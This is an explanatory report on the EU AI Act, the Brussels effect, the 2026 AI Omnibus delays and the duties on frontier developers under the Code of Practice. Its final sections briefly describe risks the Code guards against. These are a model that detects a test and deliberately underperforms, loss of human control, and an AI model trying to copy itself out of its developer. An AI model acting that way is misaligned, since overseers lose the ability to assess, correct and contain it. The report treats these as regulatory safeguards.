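# How the EU's retreat from AI regulation affected global safety norms for frontier AI

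## What is the Brussels effect, and was it expected to work for frontier AI?

The European Union adopted the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), its main law on artificial intelligence, in the spring of 2024, and the Act entered into force that August. When it was adopted, the Council of the EU, where the governments of the member states sit, announced that the law "can set a global standard", as Crum (2025) recalls in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* Within two years, the EU had dropped a proposed law on liability for AI and postponed the Act's duties on high-risk uses of AI through a regulation known as the AI Omnibus. It kept the duties on developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Whether to call this a retreat or a recalibration is disputed.

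Most frontier developers have their headquarters outside Europe, and European law does not automatically change how they test and release models elsewhere. The Brussels effect is legal scholars' theory of when EU rules influence what companies do outside the European market. Several of these scholars applied it to the AI Act before the EU changed course. Their forecasts matter for judging the retreat because it can only have removed influence that the Act would otherwise have had.

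### Two sets of rules in one law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021 as a law about applications, and rules on applications still take up most of the text. The Act bans a few practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images. Violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A longer list of uses counts as high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring, education, border control and medical devices. The classification depends on the area of use rather than the capability of the underlying model, so a crude program that ranks job applicants is high-risk while a far more powerful one that drafts holiday itineraries is not. Providers of high-risk systems must run a risk-management process and usually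 certify their own conformity, and national authorities then monitor the market. Crum counts 44 of the Act's 113 articles on this category.

Legislators added a chapter on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models late, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. These models can perform a wide range of tasks, and other firms build them into their products. Every provider of a GPAI model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them systematically, reduce the risks they find and track serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises GPAI models almost alone.

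European standardisation bodies write the technical standards for high-risk systems, as they do for lifts and toys. For GPAI models, the AI Office directs the drafting of codes of practice, with AI companies, academics and civil society groups taking part. The EU postponed the rules for high-risk applications, such as recruitment software, so the claim that it "delayed the AI Act" does not apply to frontier models, which fall under the GPAI rules.

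### Bradford's theory

The term "Brussels effect" comes from Anu Bradford of Columbia Law School. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) argued that the EU exports its standards without needing international institutions or other states' cooperation. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014), a shorter version, explains the mechanism. A foreign company must meet European rules to sell to European customers. Once it has changed its product for Europe, it may find one version cheaper than two and so apply the European rule everywhere. This is the de facto Brussels effect, which requires no action from foreign legislatures. In the de jure effect, foreign lawmakers adopt the EU's rule. Bradford expects the de facto effect to lead to the de jure effect in some cases, because companies that already bear the cost of the strict rule have a reason to lobby for it to apply to their domestic rivals. Often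 it does not, and companies follow European rules in countries whose own laws remain laxer.

The Brussels effect depends on five conditions. One is market size, meaning how much a company would lose by leaving. An EU directive on scrapped cars affected Japanese and Korean carmakers, who sold heavily in Europe, but had little effect on American ones, who sold almost nothing there. The EU also needs regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write and apply rules and the legal power to punish companies, above all by shutting them out of the market. It must also have a political preference for strict rules, since a large market with able regulators may still prefer lax ones. Only the strictest rule spreads to other countries, because a company that meets it will usually meet the others. The United States had the strictest consumer and environmental rules until the 1980s, and Europe has had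 them since.

The rule must target something that cannot move elsewhere. Consumers will not leave Europe because of EU toy rules, but a heavy tax on financial transactions could drive trading to other financial centres.

These four conditions only ensure that companies comply within Europe. Worldwide adoption depends on the fifth, which Bradford calls non-divisibility, meaning that the company cannot cheaply split its product or conduct by market. Sometimes the obstacle is legal. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, the deal ended worldwide even though American authorities had cleared it, because two companies cannot merge in one jurisdiction and remain separate in another. Sometimes the obstacle is cost, as when Dow Chemical brought its entire production into line with EU chemicals law. By contrast, film distributors easily sold DVDs with different region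 codes, and employers follow each country's labour law separately. Bradford adds that new technology can make previously non-divisible products or conduct divisible.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, recast this last condition as a comparison of profits. A company that already makes a compliant product for Europe will sell it elsewhere too if

R − v > R′ − v′ − F − D

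R is the revenue outside the EU from the compliant product, and v the running cost of compliance on those sales. R′ and v′ are the same quantities for a separate, non-compliant version. F is the fixed cost of fitting that version to other countries' rules, and D the cost of maintaining two products instead of one. The fixed cost of meeting the EU's own rules appears on neither side, because the company has already paid it to stay in Europe. A postponed rule therefore has much less influence outside the EU than one in force, because a company that has not yet built the compliant version has nothing to extend to other markets except whatever it prepared early.

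Bradford also distinguishes the conditions that governments control (regulatory capacity, strictness and the choice of target) from those that are largely given (market size and divisibility). She concluded that limits on the EU's power would most likely come from within the EU. She had in mind the euro crisis and a possible return of powers to member states, but her conclusion also applies to a delay in AI rules, which removes the strictness for as long as it lasts without shrinking the European market.

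The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law of 2018, is the standard example of the Brussels effect. Many websites around the world ask all visitors for consent to process their data, because running a separate procedure for Europeans would be a nuisance. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a finding that 58% of popular websites offered users in the United States both the right to have their data erased and the right to take it elsewhere, which the GDPR grants to people in Europe. Crum says the GDPR also inspired California's privacy act of 2018 and Brazil's of 2020. Some scholars, however, attribute part of the spread of European privacy law to an older treaty of the Council of Europe, a separate organisation, which had itself influenced the EU's rules.

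The Brussels effect starts when a Californian company that follows the AI Act for its European customers does the same for customers in Ohio. Following the Act only for European customers is legal compliance, because the Act binds providers anywhere in the world if people in the EU use their systems' output.

### What a norm is

A norm is a shared expectation about how members of a group ought to behave. A safety norm for frontier AI is an expectation about what a responsible developer does, such as testing a new model for dangerous capabilities before release or reporting a serious incident. A norm differs from a habit because when a developer breaches it, others demand an explanation and the developer feels bound to give one. Once nobody complains about breaches any more, the norm has eroded, even if it is still written down.

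A law can impose a safety norm and back it with fines. A company can write the same norm into its safety framework, the published policy that states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The company can rewrite that policy at will, though outsiders can compare the versions. Governments and companies can also pledge to follow the norm at a summit, but the main penalty for breaking the pledge is embarrassment. The norm can therefore survive the repeal of a law if company policies or pledges still support it, and it may fade even while a law requires it if nobody enforces that law.

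Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* separates four things that people call the Brussels effect: EU law that applies directly to companies abroad, copying by foreign legislatures, voluntary adoption by companies (his example is Anthropic, an American frontier developer), and the inclusion of EU standards in international agreements. Counting foreign statutes that resemble the AI Act would capture only the second. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the Act's most important influence might be as the "gold standard" for what a responsible developer of risky AI should do, even where legislators defined risk in their own way. They also noted that such influence is hard to prove, since two jurisdictions may adopt similar rules either because one learned from the other or because both faced the same problem.

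### What scholars expected

European politicians hoped EU AI rules would have more global influence than most scholars expected. In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, soon to become president of the European Commission, and Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, both called for a GDPR for AI. The Commission writes on its *AI Act* page that the law "positions Europe to play a leading role globally".

Siegmann and Anderljung, who published in August 2022, were the most confident. They thought both effects likely for parts of the proposed Act and were surest about AI in products that already undergo EU safety checks, such as medical devices and machinery. They put the EU at 15% or more of the global AI market and noted that a few multinational companies dominated the industry, which makes uniform practice easier. They judged a de facto effect "likely for some" foundation models, the term then used for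 GPAI models. Much would depend on whether the final Act covered such models and how large the market for high-risk uses became. It would also depend on whether compliance required "early forking", a change so early in development, such as in initial training, that offering a separate European version would mean building two models almost from the start.

This forecast predates ChatGPT, and the proposal it analysed contained no rules for GPAI models. Any influence on foundation models therefore had to be indirect. Developers would adjust their models to the high-risk rules so that the models could be used in European recruitment software or medical devices. The EU has since postponed those rules, which has weakened the indirect route, if it ever worked. The GPAI chapter of 2024 created a direct route that the forecast could not assess.

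They were more guarded about whether foreign lawmakers would copy the Act. They thought smaller trading partners were the most likely to do so and that California might follow, as it had on privacy, but they considered a copy in American federal law much less likely. They found only one earlier EU regulation, an environmental management scheme, for which lobbying had been shown to turn de facto adoption into de jure adoption. They found it plausible that legislators abroad would model laws on the Act because they thought it well made, or that the EU would spread its rules through negotiations and international standards bodies. They considered pressure through trade requirements implausible at the time.

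Alex Engler was more skeptical in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (June 2022), which examined the proposal by type of rule. For AI in regulated products, he expected a clear Brussels effect, though one that foreign manufacturers and international standards bodies would help to shape. For services such as hiring, he thought the effect would depend on how the software was built. LinkedIn runs one interconnected platform and would struggle to limit its compliance to Europe, whereas a firm that builds separate résumé filters for each employer could follow the Act for its European clients and ignore it for the rest. He thought websites would probably tell all visitors when they were talking to a chatbot, since adding a line of text is easy. Engler did not assess general-purpose models, so his analysis applies to frontier AI only by analogy.

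Marco Almada and Anca Radu raised another kind of objection in 2024. As Crum summarises it, they allowed that the Act might become a global standard but worried that it might spread a template that fails to protect fundamental rights, because it tries to protect them with the tools of product safety law. The argument also bears on Bradford's condition of strictness. The EU has limited powers over fundamental rights, so other countries may enact tougher rules, and a company that complies with the Act could still break them. This point is weaker for systemic-risk models, on which the EU's duties went further than those of other jurisdictions when the Act passed. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, added that many countries lack the expertise to run such a law and that some would resist it because of business pressure or a wish for digital sovereignty. He expected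 the Act to have influence, but less than the GDPR.

Crum, writing in August 2025, when the Commission was already considering a pause in the Act's implementation, doubted both halves of the theory. He argued that companies can tailor AI applications to each market, and that AI lacks the network effects that made the big internet platforms hard to divide, because users can swap one model for another. He also thought other legislatures would find little in the Act to copy whole, because it is mostly procedure, leaves many of its standards for later, and contains two regulatory strategies, either of which may come to dominate. Crum preferred the model of "experimentalist governance", in which jurisdictions facing the same uncertain problem try different rules and borrow selectively from one another. His evidence that AI can be divided by market comes largely from applications in cars, medical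 devices and phone apps, and it remains contested whether a developer can split compliance for a frontier model in the same way.

Claims about the damage done by the retreat should be judged against these forecasts, not the hopes of 2019. An American federal copy of the AI Act was improbable in 2022, so its absence now is weak evidence that the retreat did any damage. The same is true of a lack of EU influence on locally built applications, which Engler expected to escape the Brussels effect. Expectations were highest for AI in regulated products, but they have not yet been tested because the EU has postponed those duties to August 2028. For frontier models, the only guides are one conditional forecast, made before the relevant rules existed, and general arguments that point in both directions. A weak effect on frontier developers would therefore be consistent with either a harmful retreat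 or an Act that would never have had much influence abroad. Telling these apart requires evidence of what companies and governments did before and after the EU changed course, and what reasons they gave.

### Chronology, August 2024 to December 2026

- **August 2024:** The AI Act enters into force.
- **2 February 2025:** The bans on certain AI practices begin to apply, the first of the Act's provisions to do so.
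- **2 August 2025:** The duties on providers of GPAI models begin to apply, a year before the Commission can fine anyone for breaching them.
- **27 July 2026:** The AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, enters into force. Legal 500 gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.
- **2 August 2026:** The Commission gains the power to evaluate GPAI models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.
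- **24 August 2026:** The AI Office sends GPAI providers its first formal requests for information, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.
- **2 December 2026:** A new ban takes effect on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, as described in William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026).

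## What did the EU drop, delay and keep?

The AI Omnibus postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties by 12 to 16 months, loosened several smaller rules, and added two bans and new supervisory powers. Some of these additions apply directly to companies that build frontier models.

### The withdrawn liability directive

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make it easier to sue over harm caused by an AI system. In most fault-based claims, the claimant must prove that the defendant was at fault and that this fault caused the damage, which is hard when nobody outside the company can see how the system reached its output. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the system's output unless the defendant disproved it.

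In February 2025, the Commission announced in its annual work programme that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" on it. The directive had never become law, so its withdrawal removed no existing rule for frontier models. But the EU gave up a second route of enforcement. Public authorities enforce the AI Act, whereas the directive would have given injured people a better chance in court, potentially even against a frontier developer whose chatbot had harmed them.

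Part of that route survives in the revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which treats software as a product. Member states must write the directive into national law by December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not the loss of a job offer because a hiring program discriminated against the applicant.

### How the Omnibus passed

An omnibus is a single EU law that amends many provisions at once. The Commission put forward ten omnibus packages between February 2025 and June 2026, on subjects from farming to defence, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). One package, on digital rules, included the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* of 19 November 2025. This proposal would have started the high-risk duties once the Commission had confirmed that technical standards and other support were ready, with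 December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. The European Parliament and the Council made these dates fixed, so the duties will not begin sooner even if the standards are ready early.

The negotiators had to finish before 2 August 2026, when most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. Their hardest dispute was over AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as toys, machinery and medical devices. Laura Caroli (2026), who helped negotiate the original Act, describes the talks in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*. Parliament wanted to take all of these products out of the Act and have the Commission add AI requirements to each product law at an unspecified later date. Most governments disagreed. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, lobbied other governments and the Commission on the manufacturers' behalf, against the wishes of his coalition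 partner. A first attempt at a deal failed. By the second, about a week later, France and Italy had moved towards the German position.

The negotiators reached agreement on 7 May 2026, and the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Of twelve product sectors, only machinery left the Act's main framework, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law by August 2028. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) reports an example Caroli had given earlier of what a wider exemption would mean. A chatbot in a doll might tell a child to do something harmful, and nobody could hold the manufacturer accountable until the EU had updated its toy safety law.

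### The changes, rule by rule

The table shows the main changes. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Annex I lists the EU product laws that can make an AI component high-risk.

| Rule | Before | After | Relevance to frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Liability Directive | Proposal under negotiation | Withdrawn | Possible lawsuits over AI products; no duty on models lost |
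| High-risk uses (Annex III) | Duties from 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 | Indirect, through customers who build on the models |
| AI in regulated products (Annex I) | Duties from 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028; machinery under its own law | Indirect and small |
| AI literacy of staff | Ensure a sufficient level, as far as possible | Take measures to support it | Applies to developers as to other firms; little bearing on model safety |
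| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Direct, a four-month delay |
| Sexual imagery without consent; child abuse material | No specific ban in the Act | Banned from 2 December 2026 | Direct, for chatbots and image generators |
| Supervision of applications built on a company's own GPAI model | AI Office had powers where one provider made both | AI Office is sole supervisor, with exceptions, and covers whole corporate groups | Direct |
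| Codes of practice for GPAI models | Commission could give a code general validity across the EU | Commission only publishes its assessment of the code | Direct but minor |
| Duties on GPAI and systemic-risk models | From 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | Direct |

The high-risk duties are the largest part of the Act, but postponing them affects frontier developers only through their customers. When a company supplies an AI model for someone else's high-risk system, the two must agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will provide. The Omnibus names AI models in this rule and adds a fine for breaking it. The rule is also postponed, so a developer whose model is used in a European hiring tool has no duty under it until December 2027. The developer must still give the toolmaker the documentation required by the separate GPAI rules.

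The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a "safety component", which decides whether AI in a product counts as high-risk. It covers software that stops lift doors closing on a passenger and any component whose failure would endanger people, but not software that only shortens the wait for a lift. Companies somewhat larger than small businesses get simpler paperwork and lower caps on fines. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the limits as fewer than 750 employees and either annual turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. These limits exclude the large American developers.

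The AI literacy duty is one of the few rules that the EU weakened after it had begun to apply. Since February 2025, companies that provide or use AI had been required to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood it well enough. They must now take measures to support the development of that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. Caroli describes the result as closer to a duty to make an effort than a duty to achieve something. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent website, overlooks this change when it claims that the EU rolled back nothing already in force. The change matters little for frontier safety, because staff training does not test whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone attack a power grid.

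### Article 111 and systems already on the market

The delay will affect some products long after the new dates. Under Article 111 of the Act, a high-risk system already on the EU market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design changes significantly after that date. This exemption was in the original Act, but by delaying the duties, the Omnibus extends it to systems launched during the extra 12 or 16 months.

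For example, a company might launch software for ranking job applicants on 15 November 2027. Recruitment is one of the uses in Annex III, whose duties now start on 2 December. Under the original timetable, those duties would already have applied for more than a year, so at launch the company would have needed a risk-management process, suitable training data, human oversight and a check that the system conformed to the Act. Under the new timetable, it can launch without meeting these duties, and they will not apply to the software after 2 December unless its design changes.

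The exemption also covers later sales of the same software. Under the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the exemption depends on the date the first unit of a given "type and model" reached the market. If the company sells the unchanged program to a new employer in 2030, that sale is still exempt. A competitor that launches near-identical software on 3 December 2027 must meet all the duties from its first sale.

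The exemption ends when the design changes significantly. Fixing a spelling mistake on a menu would not end it, but rebuilding the program in 2029 to score applicants' video interviews as well as their written applications very likely would, and the company would then have to comply in full. Many changes are less clear, such as replacing the underlying language model with a newer version from the same supplier. The company will usually judge first whether such a change is significant, but a national authority may later disagree.

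If the company designed the system for public authorities, such as a state employment agency, both the company and the agency must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the system doesn't change. Private employers have no such deadline. The Act's bans, EU privacy law and national laws against discrimination also apply to old systems.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, told Soares that the provision was "a loophole" and that the timetable gave companies an incentive to launch their riskiest systems early, because those carry the most duties. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, expected that a large share of the high-risk systems launched before December 2027 would never have to comply. The share depends on how often companies redesign their products. Hiring software built on language models changes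 quickly, and a vendor that freezes its design to keep the exemption may lose customers to competitors that keep updating theirs. Software that changes little, such as a simple scoring formula for loan applications, could remain exempt for many years. Both critics spoke in April 2026, before the Omnibus passed, so their warnings about a rush to market were predictions.

This exemption does not cover GPAI models. Under the Act, developers must bring models released before August 2025 into compliance by 2 August 2027, whether or not they modify them. The Omnibus did not change that deadline.

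### New rules for frontier developers

The Omnibus adds two bans to the Act. One covers AI systems that generate realistic sexual images or recordings of an identifiable person without that person's consent, and the other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Neither was in the Commission's proposal. Caroli traces them to the previous winter, when Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, produced what she describes as millions of sexual deepfakes. Parliament's left-wing groups, which were in the minority, used much of their bargaining power on the bans and conceded other points to the right.

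The bans cover more than apps built for the purpose. A provider also breaks the law if it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain such material without serious technical changes to the system. The preamble's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or others report. These duties therefore apply to a company whose general-purpose chatbot can edit photographs, even if the company never intended the chatbot for this use.

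It remains unclear how strong a company's safeguards must be. Soares reports that Marie Seck and Magdalena Maier of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe criticised earlier drafts for demanding "effective" safeguards without explaining what would be good enough. They also warned that checking whether the person in a picture had consented could itself endanger privacy. The final law measures safeguards against the state of the art and against foreseeable attempts to get round them, which leaves much to the supervisor's judgement. The bans apply to AI systems, meaning finished applications, and the preamble states that they should not stop anyone developing the underlying technical ability. It is therefore less clear how the bans apply to a company that releases only a model for others to build on.

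The AI Office gains more power over applications. The Act already let it supervise applications built on a GPAI model when the same provider made both. It is now the only supervisor in such cases, and also when the model and application come from different companies in the same group. It is also the only supervisor of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own models, therefore has a single EU supervisor for both model and application. National authorities still supervise some areas, including regulated products, critical infrastructure and AI provided by the police. They also supervise, for example, a recruitment start-up that builds its software on another company's model.

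The AI Office's new powers cover only the applications it supervises. It can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and order it to explain how a system works. It can also make a company's promises legally binding and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate. The Commission's powers over GPAI models themselves come from a part of the Act that the Omnibus did not amend. The new law also entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the ordinary EU budget procedure.

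One change slightly reduces the Commission's options for dealing with frontier developers. The Commission can no longer give the Code of Practice general validity across the EU. GPAI developers can use this voluntary code, dated July 2025, to show that they meet the Act. The legislators reasoned that formal approval was unnecessary because such codes have limited legal effect. The Act's duties on documentation and on the risks of the most capable models still bind every provider they cover, whether or not it signed the code.

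### The stated reasons

In the preamble to the Omnibus, the legislators give two practical reasons for the delay. The standards explaining how companies could meet the high-risk duties were late, and several member states had not yet set up supervisory authorities. Without the standards, a maker of hiring software would have to work out for itself what the Act means by suitable training data, then pay for changes if the standards later required something else. Caroli, who does not oppose the Act, writes that the original deadline was widely considered unworkable for industry.

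Both problems were real, although member states had caused part of the second. They help explain why frontier developers got no delay. The AI Office already existed to supervise GPAI models, and the Code of Practice already set out how their developers could comply. The developers' duties had applied since August 2025, three months before the Commission proposed the Omnibus.

But late standards cannot explain everything in the package. Companies can train their staff without a technical standard, and a shortage of standards is no reason to permanently remove machinery from the Act's main framework. These changes fit better with the EU's wider campaign for competitiveness. When negotiators reached their deal, the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) described the proposal as part of a simplification agenda "to boost Europe's competitiveness".

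That campaign took much of its argument from a report that Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank, delivered to the Commission in September 2024. Draghi argued that Europe had fallen behind the United States in productivity, largely because it had missed out on the growth of digital technology, and that it needed far more investment and lighter regulation. A year later he called for pausing the AI Act's high-risk rules until their drawbacks were better understood. Caroli says the simplification drive was founded on the Draghi report and that industry demands also helped cause the Omnibus.

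### What the lobbying figures count

Campaigners say that the Omnibus reflects corporate lobbying. Soares cites an analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group with similar aims, which found that 69% of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations (NGOs). The figure covers meetings on much more than AI. It appears to come from Table.Media's *Lobby contacts* (2026), which analysed meetings held by commissioners' cabinets, or personal staff. The European Environmental Bureau's *Open Letter Pro regulation Declaration* (2026) cites that analysis as showing that 40% of the meetings were with companies and 29% with business associations, which add up to 69%, and that 16% were with NGOs.

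These meetings covered all of the Commission's work, and Airbus had more of them than any other company. An earlier count by Euronews (2025) found almost the same shares, with farming, cars, chemicals, big tech and finance dominating the agenda. It counted 492 meetings on digital issues but did not separate the AI Act from other digital laws. The 69% thus shows that business has more access to the Commission than NGOs do, but not how many people lobbied on the AI Omnibus, which side they took or whether they persuaded anyone.

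Business groups accounted for 84% of the 2025 meetings of the 13 commissioners involved in the EU's simplification drive, and civil society for 7.8%, according to The Good Lobby's *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda* (2026), which summarises a report by Corporate Europe Observatory. Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner in charge of simplification, held 182 of his 184 meetings with business. The Good Lobby, a campaign group, adds that such an imbalance is not unusual in EU policymaking.

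Vranken told Soares that all but one of the 11 or 12 participants in one Commission consultation on AI came from industry. At another workshop, on simplification, the organisers polled participants on which rules were "unnecessarily burdensome and costly for industry". Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) reports, from a study by the same two groups, that the digital industry's declared budget for lobbying the EU rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025. A later analysis by the groups, carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026), compared the Commission's digital proposals, article by article, with the published positions of large technology companies and found extensive overlap. The overlap is weaker evidence of industry influence than it looks, because a company and an official who both know that the standards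 are late may recommend the same delay independently. The groups also blamed pressure from the Trump administration.

Industry got less than it asked for. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-machine maker ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, publicly called for a two-year pause on both the high-risk duties and the duties for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. The EU delayed the high-risk duties by 12 to 16 months and did not pause the GPAI duties. Manufacturers, backed by the German chancellor, then pressed the EU to remove every regulated product from the Act, but it removed only machinery.

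## What must developers of the most capable models still do under EU law?

Five short articles of the AI Act contain the duties that industry tried and failed to get paused. Articles 51 and 52 determine which models pose systemic risk, Articles 53 and 54 cover GPAI developers in general, and Article 55 adds four duties for developers of systemic-risk models. The European Commission's *Article 51*, *Article 52* and *Article 53*, official online copies of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, show no changes from the AI Omnibus. Most of the practical detail is in the 40-page Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice.

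### Which models the duties cover

As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model trained with 10^24 operations does not count if it can only transcribe speech or only play chess. The guidelines do not bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

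Under Article 51, a GPAI model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives reasons a less advanced model might qualify, such as the number of people it reaches or the software that others build around it. The Commission must adjust the threshold when technical progress makes it necessary, for instance if better algorithms produce the same capabilities with less computation. The threshold was still 10^25 in the July 2026 text.

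Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. In the notification, the developer may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the category. A developer whose model the Commission has designated on its own initiative can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must publish and update a list of systemic-risk models.

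The two-week notification period can begin before the model exists. Training a large model "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources", according to the guidelines as quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, so a developer can usually predict that it will cross the threshold. The notification must include the estimated amount of computation and how the developer estimated it. A developer that wants to contest the classification may therefore have to describe the special characteristics of a model it has not yet trained.

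### Duties of every GPAI developer

Article 53 sets duties on documentation, copyright and training content. Developers must document how they trained and tested the model, and the AI Office or national authorities can ask to see this documentation. They must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. Their copyright policy must include a way to respect the rights publishers have reserved, and their public summary of training content must follow the AI Office's template. Article 54 requires developers based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

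Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters public, are exempt from documenting it for authorities and for companies that build on it. The exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models, so a company that lets anyone download its frontier model must provide the same documents as one that keeps its model on its own servers.

### The four extra duties

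*Article 55*, as reproduced on the independent website artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out the further duties for developers of systemic-risk models. Developers must test their models using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. They must reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release and use. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and protect both the model and the computers that hold it with adequate cybersecurity.

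Article 55 does not specify which dangers to test for, how much risk is too much, or whose attacks the security should withstand. The Act leaves these details to codes of practice and, eventually, to a European technical standard. A developer that meets such a standard will be legally presumed to comply. Following the Code gives less assurance, since its objectives state that doing so is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A developer that follows neither must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying.

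### The Code's Safety and Security chapter

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) divides the chapter into ten commitments. The chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led groups of independent experts.

A company that signs the Code must first have a written safety framework. The framework describes how the company looks for risks, how much risk it will accept, what safeguards it will add as models become more capable, and who is responsible for each task. It must also include an estimate of when the company will build a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy.

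The company then identifies the model's risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. It must complete this process at least once before releasing the model, and run lighter tests throughout development at points it has chosen in advance.

Every signatory must examine four risks. The first is that the model helps someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, for example by guiding a person with little training through work that used to need a specialist. The second is loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model. The third is cyber offence, which covers large, sophisticated attacks on computer systems, including those that run critical infrastructure. The fourth is harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, aimed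 at large populations or at individuals who make high-stakes decisions. Companies must also consider other risks to health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society, but they judge for themselves which of those count as systemic.

For each of the four risks, the company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the current model has not reached. A tier for biological risk might begin where a model lets untrained people complete laboratory work that they fail without it. The company must leave a safety margin, because tests may miss some of the model's abilities and users may later get round its safeguards. It may proceed with development, release or use only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, as necessary, until further safeguards make the risks acceptable.

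The testing rules are meant to keep a dangerous model from appearing harmless. Testers must try as hard as someone seeking to misuse the model would, with comparable tools. They must also guard against a model that detects the test and deliberately performs badly. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, since a model trained to refuse questions about nerve agents may still be able to answer them. Under the Code, 20 business days is adequate for most tests.

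Independent outside evaluators must also test the model. The company can skip this if the model is no riskier than one already assessed as safe, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. After release, the company must give outside evaluators free access for further research. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days.

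The company must name the attackers its security is meant to withstand. At a minimum, it must include insiders and a group comparable to ten professional hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The Code counts an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company as an insider. A company that expects attacks from foreign governments must plan for them too, though the Code does not list them as a separate minimum. A model less capable than one anybody can already download is exempt from the security commitment.

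The company sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining its decision to release the model. In it, the company must explain why the risks are acceptable and what would undermine that justification. The report also includes all relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, any available reports by outside evaluators, and an outline of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

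Deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm and start when the company learns that its model was involved. The company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 10 for a death. It has 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

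### One model from training plan to incident report

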